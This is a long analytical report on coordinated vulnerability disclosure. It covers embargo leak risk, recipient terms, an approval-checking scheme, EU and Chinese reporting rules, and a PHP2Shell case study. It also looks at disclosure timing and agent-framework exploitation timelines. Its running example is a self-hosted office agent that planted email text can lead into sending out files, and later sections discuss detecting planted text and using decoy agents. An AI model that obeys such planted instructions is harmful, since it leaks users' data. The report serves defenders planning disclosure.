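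The risk may instead come mostly from the act of telling someone, for example because an email goes to the wrong person. If each recipient had a single 0.3% chance of leaking on the day it heard, 200 recipients would produce a leak about 45% of the time, whether they heard 30 days or 3 days before the fix. Telling them late would not make a leak less likely, but it would give attackers 3 days to use the leaked information before the fix instead of 30. So widening the group late would still help even if the assumption about daily risk is wrong.

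The same arithmetic helps in choosing recipients. Telling the hosting company ten days early adds about a 0.1% chance of a leak and protects 6,000 organisations. Telling 195 separate organisations three days early adds about a 5.7% chance of a leak and protects only 195. This is the main reason to give so much weight to whether a recipient protects others.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who previously led the security team for the Go programming language, doubts that secrecy matters nearly as much as it used to. He argues that attackers can now ask their own AI models to find the same flaws. If there were a 1% chance each day that an attacker would find the office agent's flaw independently, the chance over 30 days would be 26%. A 1.5% risk of a leak from five recipients would be small by comparison, so bringing in more defenders would be easier to justify.

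Valsorda thinks attackers face the same bottleneck as defenders: working out which of the many possible flaws are real. An attacker with a hundred candidates could learn from a leak from the maintainers' group which one to work on, so confidentiality still has value even when AI makes flaws easy to find.

### Setting the terms

An early recipient needs to know what it may do with the information as well as when it may speak. The PHP embargo broke down partly over whether a company could ship the fix to its own users early. The office agent's maintainers could avoid that argument by asking each recipient to accept a few terms before it learns the details:

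- The embargo ends at 14:00 UTC on 3 February, unless the maintainers announce another time.
- Until then, recipients may not publish fixed versions, detection rules, blog posts or hints, or give any of these to customers.
- A recipient that sees an attack tells the maintainers and the researcher at once, with evidence, and they decide within 24 hours whether to publish early.
- A recipient that can't accept these terms says so before it receives anything.

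Space Rogue argues forcefully that a company that dislikes an embargo should refuse it or negotiate another date. In the same post, Space Rogue accepts that attacks, a vendor's deliberate concealment or an embargo that has started to harm users can justify breaking one. The maintainers can reduce the temptation to break an embargo by explaining in advance how to ask for early publication.

### Approving one text for one audience

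Even with good terms, information can spread further than anyone intended. Someone might forward a notice to one more company, or add the researcher's test email to a message that was supposed to contain only a description. Syed and Khan designed their scheme, FedTrust-CVDv2, to prevent this. Under its central rule, a person approves sending one exact text to one named audience, based on one version of the evidence. The approval has an expiry date, and if the text, audience or evidence changes, someone has to approve it again.

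The software enforces the rule with digests, document fingerprints that change if anyone alters a word. It allows a request only if all seven of its checks pass:

Permit = *I* ∧ *E* ∧ *V* ∧ *H* ∧ *B* ∧ *F* ∧ *C*

The symbol ∧ means "and". The checks are:

- *I*: the people and systems involved are eligible.
- *E*: the evidence is within scope and up to date.
- *V*: other organisations have verified the evidence as far as this action requires.
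- *H*: a person with authority has approved it.
- *B*: the audience, text and other details match the approval exactly.
- *F*: the case is in the right state, and nobody has withdrawn the approval.
- *C*: institutional requirements are met, such as a CNA's authority over a CVE.

For example, on 24 January the researcher and the maintainers approve sending the fix to the hosting company. On 31 January they need a new approval to send it to the Linux volunteers, who are a different audience, or to send the hosting company the planted text as well. AI tools may suggest recipients or draft a notice, but they can't approve sending it. If an attack begins, a person on call can authorise a less detailed emergency notice, so the rule need not delay an urgent warning.

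Syed and Khan tested the scheme on 675 constructed requests. They wrote 27 types of request, one valid and 26 with a single fault each, and made 25 versions of every type. The software accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 faulty ones. They then removed one safeguard at a time:

| Safeguard removed | Faulty requests accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Match with the approved audience | 25 |
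| Match with the approved text | 25 |
| Match with the evidence | 25 |
| Independence of the organisations that verify it | 50 |
| Check for withdrawn approvals | 50 |
| Comparison with harmless and fixed versions | 75 |

The numbers come in multiples of 25 because each safeguard stops particular types of request that Syed and Khan wrote. The test shows that the software follows its own rules and that each of the six safeguards has some effect. The 650 faulty requests were variations on 26 invented faults, so the absence of mistakes can't be used to estimate an error rate for real cases. If the requests had been independent samples from real cases, zero mistakes would suggest an error rate below about 0.5%.

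The test also can't show whether the scheme would prevent leaks, because a recipient can still pass on something it was entitled to receive. Nor does it measure how much time the extra approvals would take. Syed and Khan acknowledge both limits. Nobody used the scheme during the PHP case. A small project could get much of the benefit from a shared list of who approved which version of each message for which recipient, as long as someone always checked the list before sending.

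### When the law decides who hears

The law sometimes requires that governments be told early, even if the maintainers would rather not tell them. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. They report through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

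The duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of reliable evidence that someone has maliciously exploited the flaw. The researcher's own tests don't count, and neither does a flaw that nobody has exploited. If the threat-intelligence team had confirmed attacks on 12 January and told the maintainers that day, the deadlines would have been:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours, so 13 January |
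| Fuller notification | 72 hours, so 15 January |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |

Governments would then have heard about the flaw up to six days before the public notice due by 19 January. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this on security grounds, for example during coordinated disclosure. Under the earlier assumptions, telling 27 national teams and ENISA a week early would add about a 2% chance of a leak. That risk may be worth taking if the teams can warn victims. The manufacturer must also inform affected users about the flaw and what they can do, so the Act also encourages earlier public warnings.

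The Act covers software placed on the EU market, but generally not a hosted agent that people use entirely through a browser. It does cover server-side processing that forms part of a product, which might be the case when a vendor's desktop app can't work without the vendor's own servers. Some purely hosted services must separately report serious incidents under the EU's NIS2 directive. The Act probably covers the office agent's self-hosted version, because the maintainers earn money from the project, but it treats non-commercial open-source software more lightly, so the maintainers should ask a lawyer where they stand.

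China's 2021 rule applies much earlier. It requires providers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited it, and only encourages others to report. A discoverer who reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor should therefore expect the ministry to know about it within days. Claims Journal describes the rule more broadly than its text does, as giving any company or researcher who finds a vulnerability 48 hours to report it.

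The regulation also bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. A researcher in China could therefore report the office agent's flaw to its maintainers abroad, but the maintainers would have to share the details with any foreign threat-intelligence team.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle under an executive order to collect AI-assisted vulnerability reports, check them, remove duplicates and help get fixes to the right people. The Treasury leads it, and CISA helps to run it. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2026), taking part and reporting are both voluntary. The firm also noted that the main legal protections for companies that share such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026, so a company should check that they are still in force before relying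 on them.

Security specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive one month after the launch were most positive about its role in spreading warnings. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said telling people about a vulnerability and what they could do about it was an important job for the government. Moussouris thought removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if done well.

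Their criticisms were more specific:

- Reports enter through CERT/CC's existing system, and Moussouris said CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months.
- She also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws is a "juicy target for adversaries".
- She and others questioned the Treasury's leadership, because researchers and vendors have built up trust with CERT/CC and CISA over many years.
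- Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for it and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

Some of these critics have a stake in the answer, including Chainguard, which runs its own coordination scheme. But the concern about capacity is reasonable when a disclosure window may last only 30 days. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* also concludes that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find.

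The researcher in the office agent case has little reason to start with Gold Eagle. She already has a working contact with the maintainers, and sending Gold Eagle a copy of her report would add risk without speeding up the fix. If hospitals or power companies turned out to be using the agent, the maintainers could ask CISA to help warn them once the fix was ready.

### Small organisations hear last

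Early notice can be unfair even when nobody leaks. Big companies are more likely to have contacts among maintainers, staff who can sign a confidentiality agreement and money for a security service. Space Rogue recalls that when the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, some organisations had already had time to prepare while major Linux distributors were scrambling. Uneven treatment like this is part of why Project Zero gives no early notice.

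The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepts that disclosure needs coordination but objects to centralising it. It wants a network of cooperating organisations, so that no single country or company can decide who gets to defend themselves and when.

Payment makes the problem worse, because scarce early warnings are worth money and a scheme that sells them has a reason to keep them scarce. *Private-response landscape*, an unsigned comparison of four industry schemes that calls for some caution, lists Chainguard's Athena as serving its members first through a paid product, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell as a subscription business. OpenAI's Patch the Planet is free to maintainers. Akrites, a nonprofit scheme funded partly by members' dues, works with maintainers to fix flaws in widely used open-source software before attackers exploit them, according to the Linux Foundation.

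The usual reply is that telling one large organisation early may protect many small ones. The hosting company's 6,000 customers could include shops and charities with no security staff, and all of them would get the fix on 3 February without doing anything. If the maintainers refused to tell the company early, those customers would wait while it tested the update, and the bank would be no worse off than before.

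This reply works for the hosting company but not for the bank, which protects only itself when it hears early. It is only partly convincing for programmes like MAPP, because security companies can pass protection on to their customers, but a small organisation that buys no security product has to wait for the public patch.

The maintainers can make early notice fairer by choosing recipients according to whom they protect, never charging for access, and limiting the wider head start to three days. After publication, they could list who they told early and why. On 3 February, they should also give everyone else something useful, such as a two-line instruction to disconnect the document store. A self-hosting charity can probably follow that the same afternoon, though it may not manage to install a new release.

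## How early notice worked and failed for the PHP flaws of October 2026

Published accounts of flaws in AI agents contain little evidence about early notice, because hardly anyone besides the discoverer and the vendor seems to have received any. The PHP flaws are much better documented. AI tools helped researchers find them, but they were in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, not in an AI agent. This report includes the case because close to 100 vendors took part in the embargo, and several participants have since publicly explained and debated what they did.

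The two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, or read passwords and keys from its memory. According to Wiz, which helped find them, every PHP version of the last decade had at least one of them, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure. Their severity scores reached 9.2 out of 10.

### From discovery to release

Most of the early dates come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) describes Chainguard's part. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) record early exploitation attempts. All times are in UTC.

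| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to run code on a server, and OpenAI reports the same underlying cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | One of the researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
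| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details, and someone observes the first attempted attacks |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoy servers record a possible attempt |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP publishes its fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys record the first clear attempt |

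PHP had planned to publish on 22 October but brought the release forward by a day after the leak, The Hacker News reported. The embargo had held for about ten weeks by then, a respectable result for a group that included rival security companies and several governments.

The flaw was easy to find again once people had suitable AI tools. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, but Wiz's independent find is better evidence of this. OpenAI explains that Calif was using its GPT-5.6 Sol model as part of its own programme, so the two teams probably had similar tools and were looking in similar places. Chainguard's find is the most worrying for anyone planning an embargo, because the company needed only its own tooling and a basic prompt.

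### What defenders had ready

On 21 October, PHP released fixed versions of all supported branches, 8.2 to 8.5. OffSeq also lists source-code fixes for older branches 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Wiz thanks Akamai, AWS, Cloudflare, Fastly, Google, Microsoft and others for helping prepare guidance and ready-made protection for customers who couldn't update immediately.

Early notice was most useful when it went to companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly. They handle traffic for many websites, so one filter rule can protect owners who have never heard of PHP2Shell. The rule gives them time to update, though the PHP team warned that only an update fully protects a server.

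Other preparations were less complete, and distributors were still packaging the fixes when Chainguard published its builds. Although the embargo involved about 100 vendors, it still depended on a few people at the end. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages after the date moved. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the Foundation in September, published the code changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

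Early notice also did little for the oldest installations. The flaws go back to version 5.4, but OffSeq lists no fix for anything before 7.4. Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners could use a filter or move to a newer version, though moving may break an old website.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) notes that many sites went dark in anticipation of the patches. These shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites, a point that the newsletter Popular AI makes about the whole day's disruption. Ending secrecy a day earlier, before a fix was available, therefore disrupted services even where no attacker appeared.

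### Attempts before the patch

Arghire dates the first observed attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch. These may include the early attempts that AWS reported.

The CVE numbers didn't start circulating until 20 October, so the public leak can't explain the attempt on the 17th. Someone may have leaked the flaw privately, or an attacker may have found it independently, as Chainguard had done the night before. The attempt could also have been a test by one of the many companies preparing defences, or harmless traffic that happened to match a new detection rule. A list of the participants' own tests could rule out some of these explanations.

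OffSeq's evidence is more detailed. Its decoys are servers that look vulnerable and record what strangers send them. They received two groups of suspicious requests:

| Type of request | Senders | First seen | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the attack but lacks its most distinctive part | 4 addresses | 20 October, 21:57 | About 16 hours before |
| Includes the distinctive part | 5 addresses | 21 October, 16:21 | More than 2 hours after |

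OffSeq has less confidence in the first group, so the often-repeated figure of 16 hours is based on its weaker evidence. The distinctive part had not appeared in OffSeq's fleet in the six weeks before 20 October. It first appeared after the patch, which suggests that some attackers learned the method from the published fix or the accounts that came with it.

None of this can show that an attack succeeded. OffSeq describes the period as the first 48 hours of exploitation, but it also explains that its decoys cannot be exploited. They record only attempts, which would look much the same whether or not the attacker's method worked on real systems.

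The decoys could also easily have missed earlier attacks. OffSeq lists 13 of them, plus some for its clients. Suppose there were 100 million PHP servers. An attacker who tried 10,000 at random would have about a 0.13% chance of reaching any of the 13 decoys, and one who tried a million would have about a 12% chance. A careful attacker who chose a few valuable targets would probably never reach a decoy.

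The sensor data is good evidence that people were sending suspicious requests before the patch, and that the clearest attempts on OffSeq's decoys came after it. Investigators would have needed to examine real servers to find out whether anyone had broken in.

### The Chainguard dispute

Chainguard supplies ready-made software packages and had helped test the PHP fixes. At 07:41 on 21 October, it published builds containing the fixes, just over six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that this disregarded weeks of work by many parties.

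Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised for the extra stress but defended the decision. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who wrote its statement, disputed his account:

| Question | Lorenc | Adermann |
|---|---|---|
| Were attackers exploiting the flaws? | Several security vendors had confirmed it by Tuesday night | Vendors had reported only probing, and nobody had confirmed an exploit |
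| Did Chainguard tell the others? | He notified the group immediately | Chainguard decided alone, without any communication with the PHP team |
| Was an early release justified? | Disclosure guidelines allow it when there is evidence of exploitation | The group had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as new information came in |

Lorenc's two further reasons were that details of the coming fixes were already leaking and that Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit for it. He also pointed out that the company made its builds available to everyone, not just its customers.

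Barnes, who runs a PHP news site, thinks Chainguard made a bad decision and that the exploit reports don't hold up. He argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo would survive, because "someone is always probing". He also thinks six hours was too small a gain to justify the burden on everyone else. Barnes is not neutral on PHP, but he sets out Lorenc's reasons fairly.

The public evidence favours Adermann on whether attackers had succeeded. The PHP security team found no working exploit in use at the time of release, and Lorenc's account includes no example of a compromised server. Chainguard's exploit shows that an outsider could have built one in time, but not that an attacker did.

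Barnes's point about probing goes too far, though. Attackers constantly try old and well-known flaws, but requests that match an unpublished flaw are unusual. If several vendors really saw them, they had good reason to suspect a leak, even if every attempt failed. That justified asking the whole group for an earlier release, but it didn't justify one company releasing before the others, particularly when the group had already moved the date once.

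The disagreement about who was told may be only about wording. Lorenc may have posted to a group of security vendors that he assumed included the PHP team, or may have told everyone only after he had decided. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who was told, or when.

Anyone who installed Chainguard's builds in the six hours before the official patch was safer sooner. But anyone could also compare the fixed and unfixed versions to find the flaws, and Wiz reports that AI models let it adapt working exploits to several applications within hours. The clearer attempts that OffSeq recorded began 8 hours and 40 minutes after Chainguard's builds came out, but also after the official patch, so they can't be attributed to Chainguard's early release. OffSeq had so few decoys that the lack of attacks on them that morning doesn't show the early release was harmless either.

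The terms suggested earlier for the office agent's recipients would prevent only part of this argument, because they don't define "attack". The maintainers could add that a confirmed theft of files justifies immediate publication, while requests that only match the flaw require a joint decision. Lorenc and Adermann could still have disagreed about the reports under such a rule, but both would have known what Chainguard was allowed to do if they did.

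### What the maintainers knew in 2024

The delay before August 2026 endangered users more than the last six hours of the embargo did. In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. While fixing a problem the audit found, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory fault behind one of the PHP2Shell flaws. People discussed ways to exploit it, but nobody found a practical one.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, correctly emphasises that a small team of maintainers knew about the issue long before the public did. However, they knew only that the fault might be dangerous, and had no working attack. Greig writes that officials took no action after the audit, which is a little unfair because the security team developed several competing fixes. Each had a serious drawback, such as breaking older software or requiring changes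 to many third-party extensions.

The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on which drawback to accept. Work stopped and restarted over many months while the few developers who understood this part of PHP were busy elsewhere. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. It has since hired more security staff, and the security team is changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

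Nobody outside the project had set a date for publishing this flaw. When a researcher reports a flaw under a policy with a deadline, a divided team eventually has to choose a fix or publicly explain why it hasn't. Maintainers who find a flaw themselves face no such deadline, but they could create one by giving every suspected security flaw an owner and a date by which someone must decide what to do.

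They also need to reassess faults they once judged impractical to exploit. Calif took 12 days to go from starting an audit to reporting a working attack. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs were concerning but couldn't be exploited in 2024, so the original judgement may have been reasonable then, but it was badly out of date by August 2026.

More staff may not be enough if reports keep increasing. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to help group similar reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

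### After the release

Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire. Successful attacks followed, but fewer than many people had feared. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers had gone after targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. It linked the attackers to China. OffSeq also lists compromised devices made by Palo Alto Networks, a firewall manufacturer, and these may be among the 24.

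Ferreira's headline describes the exploit as ravaging servers, but Whittaker thinks defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* largely agrees with Whittaker in its title. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

Early notice probably helped limit the damage, since filters and fixes were ready on the first day. It is hard to say how much it helped, because other factors also played a part. The attack had to be adapted to each target's memory layout, which may have slowed less skilled attackers, and attackers could not reach the sites that went offline.

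The known break-ins don't settle the Chainguard dispute, because Corvin reported them a week after the patch. If investigators found that one of the break-ins began before 21 October, they would have to revise the view that early attackers were only probing. Lorenc's decision would then look luckier, but that wouldn't mean he had better information when he made it.

Ten weeks of preparation didn't produce a complete fix. Wiz wrote on the day of the release that the patch "eliminates all variants". Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that on 19 November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which dealt with an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Several skilled teams had checked the first patch and still missed something, which is a reason not to treat any first fix as final.

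Public attention also led to the disclosure of other flaws with less preparation. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that became public two days after the PHP2Shell patches and was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November. It affects only unusual configurations, according to OffSeq, which probably limited the harm. But users who had been told to update urgently were then left with a known flaw for almost four weeks.

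### What carries over to AI agents

Most of the PHP effort would be unnecessary for a purely hosted agent, because the vendor can deploy the fix itself, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Early notice of a flaw in such an agent mainly helps investigators find out whether data has already leaked.

Self-hosted agents are more like PHP, but usually on a much smaller scale. The office agent's maintainers can manage with three early recipients. At the invented leak rate used earlier, this adds a 0.16% chance of a leak, compared with 6.8% if 100 vendors each knew for a week. The PHP group was hard to keep small because so many companies distribute PHP or protect sites that use it.

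But small projects share PHP's shortage of people. If the office agent has two maintainers and both are asleep when the CVE number leaks, a good plan to release early won't help much. The maintainers should build and test the packages several days before the announced date, and decide who can publish them if the others are unavailable.

Flaws in AI agents would probably be rediscovered as quickly as the PHP flaws were, and may be rediscovered faster. A hint like the one Chainguard received would point a curious reader to a much smaller program than PHP, with only a few tools worth examining.

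Text planted in an AI agent's input would be harder to detect than the PHP attack, which had a distinctive part that OffSeq could search for in six weeks of old records. Planted text has no fixed part to match, so a mail filter would have to recognise the meaning of a message, and there would be no close equivalent to the filters that companies like Cloudflare prepared for PHP.

Decoys might work better for agents than they did for PHP. A threat-intelligence team could run a real copy of the office agent with a mailbox, marked fake files and no access to anything else. If a stranger's email made the agent send out those files, the team would have evidence of a successful attack, which OffSeq's servers could not provide. The difficulty would be getting attackers to email the agent, because they can find web servers by scanning the internet but would first have to find the agent's address.

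## How long to wait: prompt disclosure against time to patch

The 3 February date for the office agent comes from a policy that gives vendors 30 days for serious flaws, but that period may not suit this flaw. If attackers already know about it, every day of waiting leaves all 40,000 self-hosting organisations exposed without their knowing. Publishing warns those organisations, but it exposes any that haven't yet protected themselves to many more attackers.

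### Comparing the two harms

For any publication date, the expected harm can be written as

*H* = *N* × (*s* × *K* + *p* × *U*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of vulnerable copies |
| *K* | Average number of days before publication on which attackers have the flaw |
| *s* | Average harm per copy on each of those days, while the attacks are secret |
| *U* | Average number of days a copy stays vulnerable after publication |
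| *p* | Average harm per copy on each of those days, when anyone can learn of the flaw |

Waiting raises *K*, because attackers have longer to find and use the flaw. It also lowers *U*, because users can protect themselves sooner if a fix is ready when they hear about the flaw. The harm per copy from publishing today is *p* × *U*, using today's *U*. The harm per copy from waiting is *s* × *K* plus *p* times the later, smaller *U*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *s* × *K* is less than *p* times the fall in *U*.

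Public attacks normally far outnumber secret ones. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a paper on vulnerability timelines, summarises a study in which Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. This doesn't mean *p* is 100,000 times *s*, because an attacker with a secret method can choose the most valuable victims.

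### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

If an attacker has a fixed chance *r* of finding the flaw each day, the chance of finding it within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*d*. The two daily rates below are hypothetical.

| Daily chance | Wait | Chance that an attacker finds it | *K*, average days attackers have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30 days | 5.8% | 0.9 |
| 0.2% | 90 days | 16.5% | 7.6 |
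| 2% | 30 days | 45% | 7.5 |
| 2% | 90 days | 84% | 48.5 |

The last column matters most for the comparison, and it grows faster than the wait. At 0.2% a day, tripling the wait gives attackers more than eight times as many days with the flaw, because an attacker who finds it early has longer to use it.

Actual rediscovery rates are hard to find. *SoK*, a review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. That is about 0.016% a day, or 1.4% over 90 days, and at that rate a 90-day embargo is fairly safe.

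Maintainers now describe much more frequent rediscovery. In *Re*, a message to the open-source security mailing list oss-security, Bagnall (2026) estimates that people report "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba more than once. If the repeats typically arrive within 30 to 90 days, the daily rate of rediscovery is between 0.45% and 1.3%, and even the lower figure is nearly 30 times the old estimate. Bagnall's figure is a rough guess from one much-studied project, and it counts people who reported a flaw, who may be more or less numerous than attackers looking for it.

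An open-source flaw may also be less secret than the parties think. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites research by Pan and colleagues on public issue reports linked to CVEs. Users had opened 98.7% of these reports before the official disclosure, typically 13 days before, and about 40% contained steps for an attack. The sample leaves out flaws handled entirely in private, so it can't show how often embargoes fail. But it gives the office agent's maintainers reason to search their public tracker on the first day for user complaints that the agent opened the wrong files.

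### The two versions of the office agent

Suppose the maintainers can fix the hosted service by 9 January, five days after the report. Even if attackers had a 2% chance of finding the flaw each day, they would have it for an average of only six hours before the fix. Publishing before 9 January would expose every hosted customer, but the fix would remove that risk. If the agent existed only as a hosted service, the maintainers would then have no reason to wait much longer, and customers would benefit from hearing about the flaw while they still had logs to check.

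Hosted fixes aren't always quick. Microsoft took at least three months to fix EchoLeak on its servers. If an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a flaw each day, the chance of finding it within 90 days is 84%.

The self-hosted copies take much longer to patch after publication. Suppose secret attacks do a tenth as much harm per day as public ones, so *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 1. If the researcher published on 4 January, with no fix, the average copy might stay vulnerable for 20 days. Publishing with a fix on 3 February might reduce that to eight days, and waiting until 4 April for a more thoroughly tested fix might reduce it to seven. The table gives the expected harm per copy.

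| Publication date | At 0.2% a day | At 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January, no fix | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 February, fix ready | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 4 April, better-tested fix | 7.8 | 11.9 |

Publishing immediately is by far the worst choice at either rediscovery rate. Waiting until April is slightly better than publishing in February at 0.2% a day, and clearly worse at 2%. February and April are equally good at about 0.3% a day. The old estimate of the rediscovery rate is well below 0.3% and the rough Samba figure is above it, so a change in this rate alone could make a sensible 90-day window too long.

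The result depends just as much on what the extra time achieves. In this example, 60 more days shorten the average exposure by only one day. Suppose instead that on 3 February the maintainers have no fix but expect one in two weeks. Publishing on time might leave copies vulnerable for 15 days, while waiting to publish with the fix on 17 February might leave them vulnerable for eight. Waiting would then prevent seven units of harm per copy and add about 0.7, even at the 2% rate. A vendor that asks for more time should therefore say what will be ready at the end of it.

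### What deadlines do to vendors

Disclosure deadlines affect when vendors release fixes. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built the standard economic model of this. In it, a social planner such as CERT/CC sets a protected period before publication, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can reduce the total harm by shortening the period, which makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

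But if the period is too short, the vulnerability is published before the vendor can reasonably have a patch, and users suffer. The best deadline in the model is therefore between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

Two extensions of the model fit the office agent well. In the first, the vendor chooses the patch's quality, and users are more likely to install a better patch. Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, so the maintainers' promise of quality doesn't by itself justify waiting until April. In the second, some users have a workaround, such as disconnecting the document store. This allows a shorter period because those users can protect themselves after publication, but it can also increase total harm because users who can't apply the workaround suffer more.

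Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to study how vendors respond to disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of patching each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

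This is good evidence that publicity makes vendors patch faster, but it comes from a time when flaws were scarcer. A vendor with one urgent flaw can put more people on it, while a maintainer with 50 can mostly only change the order in which they are fixed. Some of the speed gained on the published flaw may therefore come from delaying fixes for the other 49.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds users who weigh the protection an update offers against the cost of installing it. In that model, disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when attackers can easily find unknown flaws themselves, because secrecy then does much less to protect users who don't install the update. If finding flaws is hard, the update gives attackers a method they would probably not have found, which they can use on everyone who hasn't installed it.

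AI has made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another game-theoretic paper, argues that this weakens the case for the usual 90-day wait, because several people can discover the same flaw independently, which removes the defenders' head start, and because attackers need less time to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It proposes giving defenders their head start earlier, by letting them use a new model while attackers still have only the previous generation.

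In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American participants, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, mainly with Chinese technology companies that could not get the model. The participants more than doubled their disclosures relative to the comparison group and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

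The companies were not chosen at random, and Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. His results are therefore encouraging about finding and fixing flaws, but they are little help in predicting when the 40,000 organisations that have to update the office agent themselves will do so.

### Attacks after four hours and after seven months

Two flaws in self-hosted agent software show how much the time between publication and attack can vary.

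PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several agents together. One of its older components required no login by default, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could list the agents and start whatever task the owner had set up. The harm depended on that task, which might involve files, messages or paid model use. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), a report by the security company Sysdig, describes what the company's monitoring systems recorded after the advisory appeared on 11 May.

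Flowise is an open-source tool for building AI applications. A flaw in it, CVE-2025-59528, let attackers run code on the server and had the maximum severity score of 10. The maintainers fixed it in September 2025. In April 2026, Caitlin Condon, who leads security research at VulnCheck, announced that the company's decoys had detected exploitation of the flaw for the first time, in a post quoted in Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*.

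| | PraisonAI | Flowise |
|---|---|---|
| First targeted attempt seen | 3 hours 44 minutes after the advisory | About seven months after the fix |
| Fix at that time | Newest packaged release was still vulnerable when the advisory came out | Available since September 2025 |
| What observers saw | A scanner confirmed that it needed no login, but did not start a task | Exploitation attempts from one internet address |
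| Possible targets | Not counted | 12,000 to 15,000 reachable copies, an unknown share of them vulnerable |

Clark describes the PraisonAI activity as exploitation, though the scanner seems only to have been listing vulnerable servers. Their owners are still at risk, because someone could return to the list later with a different tool. PraisonAI was not an especially prominent target, with about 7,100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

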